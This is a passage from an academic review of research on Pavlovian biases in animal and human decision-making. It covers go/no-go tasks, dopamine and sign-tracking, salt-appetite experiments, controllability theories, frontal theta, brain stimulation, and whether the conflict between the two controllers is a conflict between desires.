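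Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, cite an earlier study by Moutoussis and colleagues that found an even lower figure, a correlation of 0.10 over 6 to 18 months. Zorowitz's team suspected that the task itself was partly responsible, and turned it into a game in which people decided which robots on a conveyor belt needed repair.

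In the first experiment, 103 people learned about eight robots, four at a time, and were invited back 3, 14 and 28 days later. They chose correctly on 85% of trials in the first session and almost always in the later ones, while the Pavlovian bias shrank by half or more. The retest correlations were 0.40 for the tendency to act when they could win points and 0.47 for the tendency to hold back when they could lose them.

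The researchers suggest that people had worked out how the game was structured. Each set of four contained one robot of each kind, and a coloured light showed whether a robot offered points or threatened them. Someone who had found which of the two robots with the same light needed repair therefore knew to leave the other alone. This could make the bias look weaker even if reward cues still prompted action just as strongly.

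The second experiment removed this shortcut. Another 110 people saw 24 robots, each for only 8 to 12 trials, and a set of four no longer had to include one of each kind. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower than in the first experiment, and the bias was larger and shrank less with practice. The retest correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.69.

These figures suggest that people differ consistently in the strength of the bias, at least over two weeks. But the figures come from a model that analyses the sessions together and corrects for measurement noise, so a score from a single session would be less dependable. Zorowitz and colleagues have not shown that the differences last for months or years.

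Excluding some participants may also make the average bias look somewhat larger. Both Zorowitz and colleagues and Vahedi and colleagues left out people who did badly at acting to win, and good performance in that condition counts towards the bias. These exclusions cannot fully explain the bias, because the 2012 study found the same pattern in all 47 of its participants.

### Rewards now and rewards later

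All these studies compare winning with losing. Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2025), in *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population*, instead compared two rewards that would arrive at different times. Each of 389 people first made a series of choices that established what smaller sum today was worth as much to them as €28 in 120 days. They then did a go/no-go task in which some cues offered that sum today and others offered the €28 later. At the end, a lottery gave them a chance to receive one of the rewards they had earned.

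People pressed more for immediate rewards than for delayed ones, whether pressing was right or wrong. The effect was small. Someone who would otherwise press half the time would press on about 55% of trials for the immediate reward and 45% for the delayed one. An earlier study by the same group found an effect of almost the same size, so the average seems fairly stable. But many people showed no effect or the opposite one.

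The result is puzzling if one learned value drives both controllers, because two rewards that are worth the same to someone should then prompt action equally. However, the rewards may not have been perfectly matched. When people rated them separately, they found the immediate one more attractive on average, although they did not consistently rank it higher. These differences in rating did not predict the strength of the bias, but Burghoorn and colleagues accept that they may have contributed to it.

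A model with a response bias and a model with biased learning fitted these choices about equally well, and a model with both fitted slightly better. Only the response-bias model passed all the researchers' checks, which included recovering known settings from simulated data. Its estimates of the bias had no detectable relationship with alcohol use, smoking, depression, anxiety, hyperactivity, disordered eating or impulsivity. Few participants had severe symptoms, so the study provides little evidence about patients.

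### Changes during therapy

In *Early reduction in aversive Pavlovian bias as a mediator of anhedonia improvement*, Berndt, Crawley and colleagues (2026) tested whether behavioural activation, a treatment for depression, changes the bias. Patients plan worthwhile activities and carry them out whatever their mood. If depression makes people hold back too readily from possible harm and respond too weakly to possible reward, this therapy might correct both.

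The researchers randomly assigned 152 patients to do the go/no-go task either during therapy or while waiting for it. By the third week of therapy, the bias had shifted in the expected direction in the treated group and slightly the other way in the waiting group. The difference was 0.65 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. Treated patients also reported more pleasure in everyday experiences than those waiting, but general symptoms of depression improved about equally in both groups.

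The main analysis included only 23 treated patients and 37 waiting for treatment, because most of the others had dropped out or not completed the tests. When Berndt and colleagues estimated the missing data statistically so that all 152 patients could be included, the difference was no longer significant. The main measure also relied on the assumption that the pull of reward and the inhibiting effect of loss change by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it cannot show that both changed.

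Patients who became less inhibited by possible losses tended to report more pleasure. Berndt and colleagues measured both changes over the same period, so the weaker bias might have increased the patients' pleasure or resulted from it.

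## Do both tendencies really draw on one value?

The idea that one learned value drives both kinds of control combines three claims, and each could be true without the others. The first is that a single reward signal trains both controllers. The second is that the brain stores a single value for each situation, which both controllers use. The third is that the same things count as good for both controllers.

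Dayan and colleagues assume all three in their 2006 model, which keeps the model simple. The same grain trains every number the simulated pigeon learns. The state value v triggers pecking and is also the baseline for the instrumental advantages. Grain is the only thing either controller values, and the Pavlovian controller differs only in having a small, rigid set of actions for getting it.

Even in this model, the controllers share less than "one value" suggests. The instrumental controller's baseline, v, cancels out when the bird chooses, so v affects the choice only through the Pavlovian controller.

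In another kind of model, the actor-critic, both controllers could use the same stored value. The critic learns the values of situations, and its prediction errors train the actor, which holds the preferences for actions. The value of a light could then both reinforce the presses that turn it on and make the animal approach it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, consider the critic a natural candidate for supporting both Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning.

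### Evidence for sharing

When a reward is better than expected, dopamine neurons fire faster for about 200 milliseconds. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) made these neurons sensitive to light in mice and imitated the burst with a light pulse, which was enough to reinforce an action. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that learned to press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Some kept pressing even when a foot shock came with the stimulation.

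Similar bursts can also produce Pavlovian learning. In *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, experimenters paired cues with brief stimulation of dopamine neurons, without food. The cues alone came to excite dopamine neurons and trigger conditioned behaviour.

The learning looks like temporal-difference learning. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, five mice smelled an odour that preceded such stimulation on 75% of trials. Over training, the odour began to raise dopamine, the expected stimulation raised it less, and dopamine dipped when the stimulation did not come.

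So the same type of signal can train both controllers, but it may not be a single signal. In the experiments that paired cues with stimulation, some dopamine neurons gave cues their motivational value, while others, which projected to a different part of the striatum, invigorated movement.

Cues provide a second kind of evidence. If the same value makes a cue both attractive and worth working for, the animals most drawn to a cue should also work hardest to produce it. Srey, Maddux and Chaudhri (2015), in *The attribution of incentive salience to Pavlovian alcohol cues*, gave 11 rats 27 sessions in which a lever slid into the cage for ten seconds before alcohol arrived. For another 12 rats, the alcohol came midway between appearances of the lever.

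The rats for which the lever predicted alcohol initially went to the place where the alcohol arrived, but with more training they turned to the lever. In a later test, poking their noses into one hole brought the lever back for 2.5 seconds, and poking into another did nothing. Only these rats preferred the first hole, and those that had touched the lever more in training tended to poke more. A shared value would produce this result, but so would differences in how well the rats had learned that the lever predicted alcohol.

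### Learning with dopamine blocked

In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) compared two lines of rats, bred for moving about either a lot or a little in a new place. In each trial, a lit lever appeared for eight seconds, and then a food pellet dropped into a tray. The active line reliably becomes sign-trackers, which approach the lever, and the other line becomes goal-trackers, which approach the tray. Both lines learned their responses at about the same rate, so the lever seems to have predicted food equally well for both.

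The lever was more desirable to the sign-trackers, though. Rats of both lines would nose-poke to bring it back for two seconds without food, but the effect was larger in the sign-trackers.

The researchers measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens over six sessions, in five rats of each line. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew while the response to the pellet shrank, as expected of a prediction error. In goal-trackers, the response to the pellet did not shrink, although they had learned when it was coming. Eleven ordinary rats, six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers, showed the same two patterns, so selective breeding had not created the difference.

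Flagel and colleagues then gave 22 rats of the sign-tracking line and 16 of the goal-tracking line a drug that blocks dopamine receptors before each of their first seven sessions. The drug suppressed both responses, either because the rats were not learning or because they could not show what they had learned. Before the eighth session, the rats received salt water instead of the drug. The goal-trackers now approached the tray as readily as rats that had never had the drug, but the sign-trackers still did not approach the lever normally. The sign-trackers seem to have needed dopamine to learn their response, whereas the goal-trackers needed it only to perform theirs.

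Later work qualifies this result. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports that rats needed D1 dopamine receptors to learn either response, but needed D2 receptors only to learn sign-tracking. The drug used by Flagel and colleagues blocks both types, so by this account it should have impaired goal-tracking too. The later experiment also used different cues for the two responses, a lever for sign-tracking and a click for goal-tracking, while Flagel and colleagues gave both lines the same lever. A recent review, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, lists several other ways of disrupting dopamine that impaired sign-tracking but spared goal-tracking. Sign-tracking therefore seems to depend more on dopamine than goal-tracking does, but the evidence that goal-tracking can do without dopamine is weaker.

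The result counts against dopamine as a universal teaching signal for reward. It separates Pavlovian from instrumental learning less clearly, because the pellet came regardless of what the rats did, so both responses could be Pavlovian. Dayan and Berridge suggest that goal-trackers may instead rely on instrumental expectations or on habit. But the goal-trackers' nibbling at the tray is hard to explain as a way of getting food.

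The nose-poking results even suggest some sharing between the controllers. Rats that were more attracted to the lever also worked harder to produce it, so Pavlovian approach and instrumental reinforcement were correlated. Neither simply reflected how well the lever predicted food.

### A cue for disgusting salt

A stored value summarises past experience, so it should change only after new experience. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, using a reward that can change from bad to good overnight.

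Researchers implanted tubes in the mouths of 12 rats. One lever slid into the cage with a sound before each rat received a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite side came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed against the far wall.

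After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, the levers appeared again, but without any solution. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers.

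The rats did not taste the salt again until later that day, when their faces showed mostly signs of pleasure, such as licking movements, instead of disgust. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution since.

The prediction-error rule cannot explain the rats' first approach to the salt lever, which came before they had tasted the salt as pleasant. Suppose the lever has a stored value of −1, the salt is now worth +1, and the learning rate is 0.2. Under the rule, the lever's value rises to −0.6 after one pleasant taste and becomes positive only after the fourth.

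The experiment used only 12 rats, and their experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for them to treat another lever as attractive. But that experience cannot explain why the salt lever became attractive overnight while the control lever did not.

It is less certain that the approach was purely Pavlovian. The salt had always arrived in the rats' mouths whatever they did, so touching the lever had never produced any. But they might still have expected to find salt at the lever. An omission rule, under which touching the lever cancels the salt, could test this. Dayan and Berridge expect that the rats would touch the lever anyway, but the experiment did not include such a rule.

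### Incentive salience

Robinson and Berridge explain the result by incentive salience, the property that makes a reward cue attractive and "wanted". *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1970s, Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivating properties of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s, Toates added that how strongly the cue motivates an animal depends on the animal's bodily state, just as food is more rewarding to a hungry animal. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, distinguish this "wanting" from "liking", the pleasure in the reward, and from learning which cues predict which outcomes.

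The dopamine recordings are consistent with this theory but not conclusive. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* interprets the difference between the two kinds of rat as evidence that dopamine makes cues attractive rather than only signalling prediction errors. Another review, *Beyond dopamine*, takes the same difference to suggest that only sign-trackers learn their response from dopamine prediction errors. In sign-trackers, the lever becomes more predictive and more attractive at the same time, so their dopamine responses alone cannot show which change dopamine reflects.

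*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* adds bodily state to the temporal-difference model. In the form that Robinson and Berridge use for the salt lever, the pull of a cue is:

pull = r + log κ + γ × v(next situation)

Here r is the immediate reward the animal has learned to expect, and κ (kappa) represents the current state of its brain and body. If this state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose the salt has been worth −1 and nothing of value follows it. The lever then repels the rat if κ is below about 2.7 and attracts it if κ is higher.

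The equation describes the change but doesn't explain how the brain produces it. In another version of the equation, κ multiplies r, so a larger κ would make the salt lever even more repellent. More importantly, κ has to rise for the salt lever but not for the sugar lever. The animal must therefore know which lever predicts salt, and a stored value doesn't contain this information.

### Predicting the outcome itself

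Dayan and Berridge conclude that Pavlovian prediction can be model-based, meaning that it can work out a value when needed from knowledge of what leads to what, as goal-directed control does. Researchers had usually assumed that it was model-free, relying only on stored values as habit does.

In its simplest form, a model-based value is a sum over the possible outcomes:

v(cue, bodily state) = sum of [probability of the outcome given the cue × worth of the outcome in that state]

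If the salt lever always predicts salt, its value is the value of salt. When that changes from −1 to +1, the lever's value changes with it, and the sugar lever's value stays the same. The rat needs no elaborate planning for this, and the lever may do little more than remind it of the taste. Specific transfer also requires the rat to predict which food is coming, because two equally good foods have the same value and can't be distinguished by value alone.

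It is hard to explain how a deficient rat values salt, since it has never experienced salt in that state. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that nobody can fully explain this step. The ability may be inborn and quite primitive, because rats without a neocortex can still change their response to salt cues when they become deficient. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* shows that the bodily state also affects the dopamine system. When rats had enough sodium, tasting salt reduced the activity of their dopamine neurons. When they were deficient, it produced larger peaks of activity than sugar had.

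In the salt-lever experiment, when salt-deficient rats saw the lever, a marker of recent activity also rose in the region that contains dopamine neurons, before the rats tasted salt. This suggests that the dopamine system can respond to values the brain has just worked out, as well as stored ones.

Instrumental control seems slower to adjust to the new state. In earlier experiments, salt-deficient rats did not favour actions that had earned salt until they had tasted it while deficient. If so, the two controllers can briefly assign salt different values. But this compares separate experiments, and in one older study, salt-deficient rats did press more on a lever associated with salt. Such a lever is both a cue and something to press, so either controller could have produced the extra presses.

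Dayan and Berridge also describe how the two controllers could share the same knowledge and still behave differently. Both might compute that salt is now good, but with some uncertainty because the state is new. Instrumental control also depends on predicting whether the action will produce the salt, which adds more uncertainty, so an old habit could control behaviour until the rat tastes the salt. The Pavlovian response needs only the link between cue and salt, so it avoids this added uncertainty.

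### When the old value persists

Some Pavlovian responses change more slowly than the approach to the salt lever. Nasser, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, taught 60 rats that a light came before food pellets. They then made half the rats ill after eating the pellets, while the others had the pellets and the illness on different days. When the light came on again without food, rats that later proved to be sign-trackers kept going to the food cup even if the pellets had made them ill. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports a similar difference between sign-tracking and goal-tracking responses, although Cinotti and colleagues mention a study by Derman and colleagues that contests this finding.

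A model-free value would explain this persistence, since the light had never been followed by illness. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the prediction may instead become less specific with long training. The light might come to predict "tasty food" rather than a particular pellet, and would then stay attractive after that pellet had become unappealing. They also suspect that a bodily need changes the value of a cue more directly than a learned aversion does. These explanations are hard to tell apart, because a vague enough prediction behaves much like a stored value.

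Nasser and colleagues also tested whether sign-trackers simply give cues more value. If they do, their cues should be better at making other cues valuable. In a second experiment with 24 rats, a sound that came before a food-predicting light gained value regardless of whether the rats later became sign-trackers. This is weak evidence against the idea, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected in so few rats.

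### What the conflict requires

A single stored value used by both controllers cannot explain the first approach to the salt lever or specific transfer, so it does not work as a general account. Stored values may still account for some Pavlovian responses, but the brain appears to have other ways of valuing a cue.

The evidence supports only a weaker form of the claim that one reward signal trains both controllers. Dopamine bursts can teach an animal both to act and to respond to a cue, but they may come from several systems, and some learning about cues seems to depend on them much less. The claim that both controllers assign value to the same things is the best supported, at least in familiar conditions. An animal will usually work for the same food that attracts it to a cue, though the controllers may assign that food different values for a time when the animal's needs change.

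The conflict on the omission schedule does not require a shared stored value. It requires an expectation of grain that triggers pecking and rises when the pigeon holds back, and the pigeon must also learn that holding back earns the grain. Two systems could do this, as in the model by Lesaint and colleagues, where the Pavlovian and instrumental systems learn their values separately. Some artificial agents also have a separate Pavlovian value for punishment.

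If the two controllers used separate values, the strength of the conflict could also change without any change in what the bird knows about its actions. In the 2006 model, with ω = 0.8 and μ = 5, the bird holds back on about 38% of trials. If hunger doubled the worth of grain for both controllers, that figure would fall to about 34%. If hunger doubled it only for the Pavlovian controller, the figure would fall to about 26%.

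"One reward" therefore describes the source of the conflict more accurately than "one value". The pigeon learns from the same grain both to hold back and to find the key attractive, whether or not its brain stores the two lessons in the same place.

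## What sets the strength of Pavlovian influence?

In the 2006 simulations, the modellers choose the Pavlovian weight ω. Dayan and colleagues interpret it as an assumed reliability, meaning how far an animal relies on the fixed response to guide its actions. They expect evolution to have set most of it, but think experience might revise it.

### Why the default might be high

Suppose that approaching a sign of food earns the food in 19 of every 20 situations, and that only staying away earns it in the twentieth. An animal with no initial preference gets the food on half of its first encounters. An animal that starts by approaching gets it on 95% of them, without having to work out any consequences first. But in the twentieth situation it may lose many meals before it changes its behaviour, if it ever does.

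For this reason, Dayan and colleagues expect ω to be fairly high by default. They suggest that a separate control process could lower it when the fixed response interferes, or that it could fall as the animal learns how well such responses work in a particular environment.

### Learning whether actions matter

Dorfman and Gershman (2019) make the second idea precise in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, where they treat the two controllers as rival predictors of reward. The Pavlovian predictor learns one probability of reward for each cue, while the instrumental predictor learns a separate probability for each action in the presence of each cue.

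The instrumental predictor can learn everything the Pavlovian one can, and more, but chance distorts its estimates more easily. Suppose a cue brings reward half the time whatever a person does. The person presses twice and wins both times, then holds back twice and wins neither time. The instrumental averages are 100% for pressing and 0% for holding back, although the true rate for both is 50%. The Pavlovian average over the same four trials is 50%, which is correct.

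In the theory, the weight w, which plays the same role as ω, is the probability that outcomes do not depend on actions, given what has happened so far. It depends on a running total, L:

change in L = log(chance the Pavlovian predictor gave the outcome / chance the instrumental predictor gave it)

w = σ(L)

For example, the Pavlovian predictor might estimate a 50% chance of reward after a cue, while the instrumental predictor estimates 75% if the person presses. A rewarded press then lowers L by 0.41, and an unrewarded press raises it by 0.69. If the true chance of reward after a press is 75%, L falls by an average of 0.13 per press. With the two predictors held constant, ten presses at that average rate would lower w from 0.5 to about 0.21. If the 75% estimate came from a lucky run and the true chance is only 50%, L instead rises by an average of 0.14 per press.

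The bias should therefore be stronger when people have little control over what happens, and it should fade as they gather evidence that they have control. Since w describes the environment as a whole, one uncontrollable cue should also strengthen the bias in responses to other cues.

Dorfman and Gershman tested whether control over rewards affects the strength of Pavlovian bias, using a go/no-go task in which people could win but not lose. Pressing for one coloured square earned a reward 75% of the time, as did not pressing for another. Only a third square, the decoy, differed between conditions. In the low-control condition, it gave a reward half the time whatever people did. In the high-control condition, pressing for it earned a reward 80% of the time. They measured the bias as the difference in accuracy between the first two squares.

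The bias was larger with the uncontrollable decoy, both when 185 people each had one kind of decoy and when 129 people had both kinds in turn. The effects were small, at 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations respectively. With an effect of 0.31, a randomly chosen person with the uncontrollable decoy would show more bias than one with the controllable decoy about 59% of the time. A general habit of pressing can't explain the difference, because the controllable decoy was the one that rewarded pressing. But that decoy also let people win more often, so the bias might have depended on how often they won rather than on how much control they had.

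The bias also shrank over the 40 trials with each square, as predicted. This is weaker support, because a constant weight could produce the same decline. As people learn, the values of the two actions move apart, so the same Pavlovian influence changes fewer choices. Still, in both experiments, a model with a changing weight fitted the choices better than one with a constant weight.

The theory has more trouble explaining the pigeons. On an omission schedule, the bird has complete control over the grain. Suppose it has learned what pecking does but still pecks on half the trials. The Pavlovian predictor gives each outcome a 50% chance, while the instrumental predictor gives it nearly 100%, so each trial roughly halves the odds that the grain is uncontrollable. Even if evolution had set those odds at a million to one in favour, 20 trials would bring them to about even. Yet some of the Williamses'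 birds kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials. Dorfman and Gershman leave the omission schedule for future work.

Algermissen and den Ouden, in *Goal-directed recruitment of Pavlovian biases through selective visual attention*, raise a similar objection about people, who often make biased errors even in environments they know well. They propose that instrumental control sometimes recruits Pavlovian control. Someone who plans to act may look more at the possible reward, which makes acting easier. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* tries another alternative in simulated agents, basing the Pavlovian weight on how uncertain outcomes are.

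### A signal over the frontal cortex

If the weight changes from trial to trial, theta activity might change with it. Theta is a rhythm of four to eight cycles per second that scalp electrodes pick up over the middle of the frontal cortex. *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh, 2021) reanalysed recordings from 34 adults who had done the go/no-go task with both wins and losses. It estimated each person's weight on every trial from their choices, then looked at theta just after the cue appeared.

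Theta activity was weaker on the trials with the highest estimated Pavlovian weights than on those with the lowest. Gershman and colleagues suggest that a belief in control increases theta activity, because suppressing a Pavlovian response is only worthwhile for people who think their actions affect the outcome. The difference in theta only just reached statistical significance, and the evidence that the weight changed at all was less decisive than in the 2019 experiments.

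Brain scans of 30 other people gave mixed results. When the estimated weight was high, part of the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in stopping actions, responded more to cues that required holding back than to cues that required a press. When the weight was low, there was no clear difference. But activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the weight, whereas most earlier studies found more activity there when people felt in control. The scans did not cover the midcingulate cortex, where the theta rhythm probably originates.

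Theta also rises when the two controllers disagree. In *Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases*, Swart, Frank and colleagues (2018) recorded theta in 34 people doing a two-key version of the task. On correct trials, theta was stronger when people had to hold back to win or act to avoid a loss. The increase came 450 to 650 milliseconds after the cue, early enough to influence the choice, since the average response came at 753 milliseconds.

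Using two keys also let the researchers separate the cue's direct effect on responding from biased learning. Stronger theta went with a weaker direct effect but did not seem to change the learning bias. Synchrony between the midfrontal rhythm and rhythms over the motor and lateral prefrontal cortex predicted this weakening better than midfrontal theta alone. A signal that suppression is needed may therefore have to reach other regions to have an effect.

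### Stimulating the brain

Recordings cannot show that frontal activity weakens the bias, so several groups have tried to change the activity directly. In *Causal role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in modulating the balance*, Kim, Hur and colleagues (2023) passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for 20 minutes on three days in a row. On the third day, participants did a go/no-go task in which they could win money or receive an electric shock.

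The estimated Pavlovian bias for punishment was −0.06 in the 17 people who received the current and 0.41 in the 14 who received a sham treatment. The uncertainty interval for the difference barely excluded zero, running from −0.94 to −0.006. A simpler comparison of accuracy gave a clearer result in the same direction. The current did not reduce the bias for reward, but neither group showed a reliable bias for reward. People who received the current also chose less randomly and were less inclined to press in general, so the stimulation may have improved their performance more broadly.

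The results of a second stimulation experiment contradicted both the researchers' expectations and the controllability theory. In *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control* (2023), Sedlinská, Bolte and colleagues had 57 people play three blocks of a card game. In the first and third blocks, the correct response brought the better outcome 80% of the time. In the second, outcomes were random, and 30 people received a current over the medial prefrontal cortex while the others received sham stimulation.

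The researchers expected the bias to grow when people lost control, and the current to reduce it. Instead, the bias fell during and after the random block, and the current counteracted this fall. The current had no detectable effect on theta afterwards. Sedlinská and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment with the same electrode arrangement, stimulation during a loss of control had reduced the bias.

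Practice might explain the fall, since the bias often weakens as people get used to the task. Everyone in the 2023 experiment lost control in the second block, so no comparison group showed the effect of practice alone. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making* included such a comparison. In the groups without active stimulation, the model-estimated bias fell less between the first and second blocks when people had lost control, as the theory predicts. But a simpler measure, based on how often people pressed for each kind of card, showed no difference.

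Sedlinská and colleagues suspect that the strength of Pavlovian influence depends on how much control people feel they have. In the earlier experiments, people without control won and lost as often as people with it, and did not feel that they had lost control. In the random block, wins also became rarer. To test the idea, experimenters would need to change the feeling of control separately from the number of wins.

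Ultrasound can reach deeper brain regions than a current applied to the scalp. In *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, 29 people did the go/no-go task after 80 seconds of ultrasound aimed at the anterior cingulate cortex, after ultrasound aimed at the anterior insula, and after a sham treatment. The cingulate is close to the probable source of midfrontal theta, so one might expect disturbing it to change how strongly cues trigger or inhibit action.

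Ultrasound to neither the insula nor the cingulate produced a detectable change in this response bias. Ultrasound to the insula reduced the learning bias by 0.79 standard deviations. Ultrasound to the cingulate increased a third bias, called persistence bias, by 0.73 standard deviations. This is a tendency to repeat the last response to a cue that offers a win, and to switch from the last response to a cue that threatens a loss, whatever the outcome was.

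The results show that "Pavlovian bias" can refer to several tendencies that change independently, so a single weight would describe them poorly. The study found no effect of the ultrasound on the response bias, but the cingulate may still play a role in it, because 29 people may be too few to detect a small change and the researchers did not measure whether the ultrasound excited or inhibited the tissue.

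### Differences between groups

*Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* compared 36 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37 healthy people in the two-key task. The patients had a stronger Pavlovian bias (estimated difference 0.56, interval 0.04 to 1.04) and learned more slowly.

Theta rose on conflict trials in both groups, so the patients' brains seemed to register the conflict. But in the patients the rise lasted from 424 to 800 milliseconds after the cue, continuing past their average response time of 700 milliseconds. In the healthy group it ended by 650 milliseconds, before the average response at 679. The healthy group also showed more synchrony between midfrontal and motor regions during conflict, while the patients showed no clear increase. The researchers conclude that the control signal arises in these patients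 but comes too late, or does not reach the motor system well enough, to stop the response.

Peng and colleagues found the opposite in their transfer experiment, in which patients with the same disorder showed a weaker Pavlovian influence. Patients might differ from healthy people in only one kind of task, but with 30 to 40 people in each group, chance could also have produced one of the results.

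Findings for other conditions also vary. Zorowitz and colleagues cite studies that found a larger Pavlovian bias in people exposed to trauma and in people with first-episode psychosis, but a smaller one in people with depression or schizophrenia.

Age may matter too. Raab and Hartley (2020), in *Adolescents exhibit reduced Pavlovian biases on instrumental learning*, tested 61 people aged 8 to 25 with robots that gave or took away tickets. The median estimate of the bias was 1.39 in children, 0.23 in adolescents and 0.40 in adults, not the steady decline with age that they had expected. The drop after childhood is much larger than the difference between adolescents and adults, and each age group had only about 20 people.

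Other studies have found stronger Pavlovian learning in adolescence. *Adolescents flexibly adapt action selection based on controllability inferences* explores whether controllability could reconcile these findings. If adolescents are especially sensitive to how much control they have, they could show less Pavlovian bias than adults in tasks that give them control and more in tasks that don't.

Training might also weaken the bias. *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning* reports that most attempts to change the bias have failed, but that Ereira and colleagues reduced it by training people on a gamified version of the task.

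### The will as suppression

The first of Dayan and colleagues' two ideas, which they discuss at the end of their paper, is that a control process lowers ω. The psychologist George Ainslie, and later the economists George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, describe the will as the faculty that keeps people's long-term preferences from giving way to short-term ones. Dayan and colleagues think something similar happens whenever effortful, goal-directed control overrides a Pavlovian response or a habit. They call this "top-down quashing".

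Loewenstein and O'Donoghue also assume that using willpower takes effort, which people have to weigh against what it gains them. The pigeon model shows how this could leave some of the bias in place. With μ = 5, lowering ω from 0.8 to 0.6 would earn the bird about 19 more rewards per hundred trials, but lowering it from 0.2 to 0 would earn only about 4 more. If both steps took the same effort, the second might not be worth it.

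Dorfman and Gershman's theory does not require such effort, because the weight depends on the evidence. The two accounts could both be right, with evidence setting the usual weight and effort lowering it further on particular trials. Giving people a second task that occupies their attention could test whether effort plays a part. If holding back depends on effort, they should make more biased errors, even if they know that their actions affect the outcome.

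### Habits and planned actions

Dayan and colleagues also predict that Pavlovian responses interfere more with habits than with planned actions. An animal that plans can foresee that it will lose the food if it approaches the cue. When an animal acts from habit, only stored values compete with the pull of the cue, and comparing the two doesn't reveal that approaching is a mistake.

This would help explain why the Brelands' pigs carried their coins properly for weeks before they began to drop and root at them. Long training tends to turn planned actions into habits, which would leave the pigs more susceptible to the coin's attraction. Such cases are hard to explain with the controllability theory, because more experience of a task in which actions affect the outcome should lower the Pavlovian weight. But the delay could also be explained by the coin's growing attraction, without any change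 in how the pigs controlled their actions.

The 2006 simulations could not have produced this prediction, because their model, for simplicity, has only a habitual instrumental controller and so cannot compare habits with plans. The human experiments on controllability, theta and brain stimulation do not test the prediction either, because their tasks don't separate habits from plans. The bias weakened with practice in several of these experiments, but this may not count against the prediction, since a few dozen trials with each cue may be too few to form a habit.

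Dayan and colleagues propose testing this more directly in animals by damaging brain regions to shift the balance between habits and plans. In heavily trained rats, for example, switching off the infralimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, restores goal-directed behaviour. If the prediction is right, switching it off in a rat that has begun to misbehave like the Brelands' pigs should make the rat do the task properly again, even though the cue still predicts food just as well.

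## Is this a conflict between desires?

A pigeon that loses its grain by pecking resembles a dieter who decides against cream buns and then buys one. Both seem to want two things at once. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as a desire, but the main explanations also predict different behaviour from a tempted animal or person.

### Same goals, different actions

Dayan and colleagues think that the pigeon's two controllers assign value to the same things and differ only in the actions they direct at them. Extending this idea to people, they suggest that a dieter may lapse because a bun within reach triggers an approach response, rather than because a desire for pleasure now outweighs a desire for health later, as is commonly thought. Food within reach can usually be eaten soon, so a response to nearby things can look like impatience. They don't think this explains all impatience,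 because people also discount the future unevenly in purely cognitive tasks, where there is nothing to approach. Dayan returns to these ideas in *When will's wont wants wanting* (2021) and still calls conflicts between temptation and long-term goals "putative".

The omission schedule supports this view in one respect. Pecking cancels grain that is due within seconds, so holding back serves both the bird's short-term and long-term interests. Unless pecking is rewarding in itself, the bird isn't choosing a small reward now over a larger one later.

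It is less clear that Pavlovian control has a goal. A goal normally helps select the actions that would achieve it, but the pigeon pecks whether or not pecking achieves anything. It may not be pecking to get grain, even if the response evolved because it helped pigeons eat.

### Can a desire ignore consequences?

Many philosophers define desiring something as being disposed to bring it about, a view that Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, calls the action theory. By this definition, a pigeon that desires grain tends to do whatever it has learned will get it grain. In the 2006 model, the bird correctly learns the values of pecking and holding back, so its pecking doesn't come from a mistake about how to get grain. Under the action theory, then, only its tendency to hold back expresses a desire for grain.

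The bird is plainly disposed to peck the key, but that doesn't seem enough to show that it has a separate desire to do so. If it were enough, a person who blinks at every puff of air would have a desire to blink. The philosopher Warren Quinn made a similar point with an imaginary man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say that this man wants the radios on.

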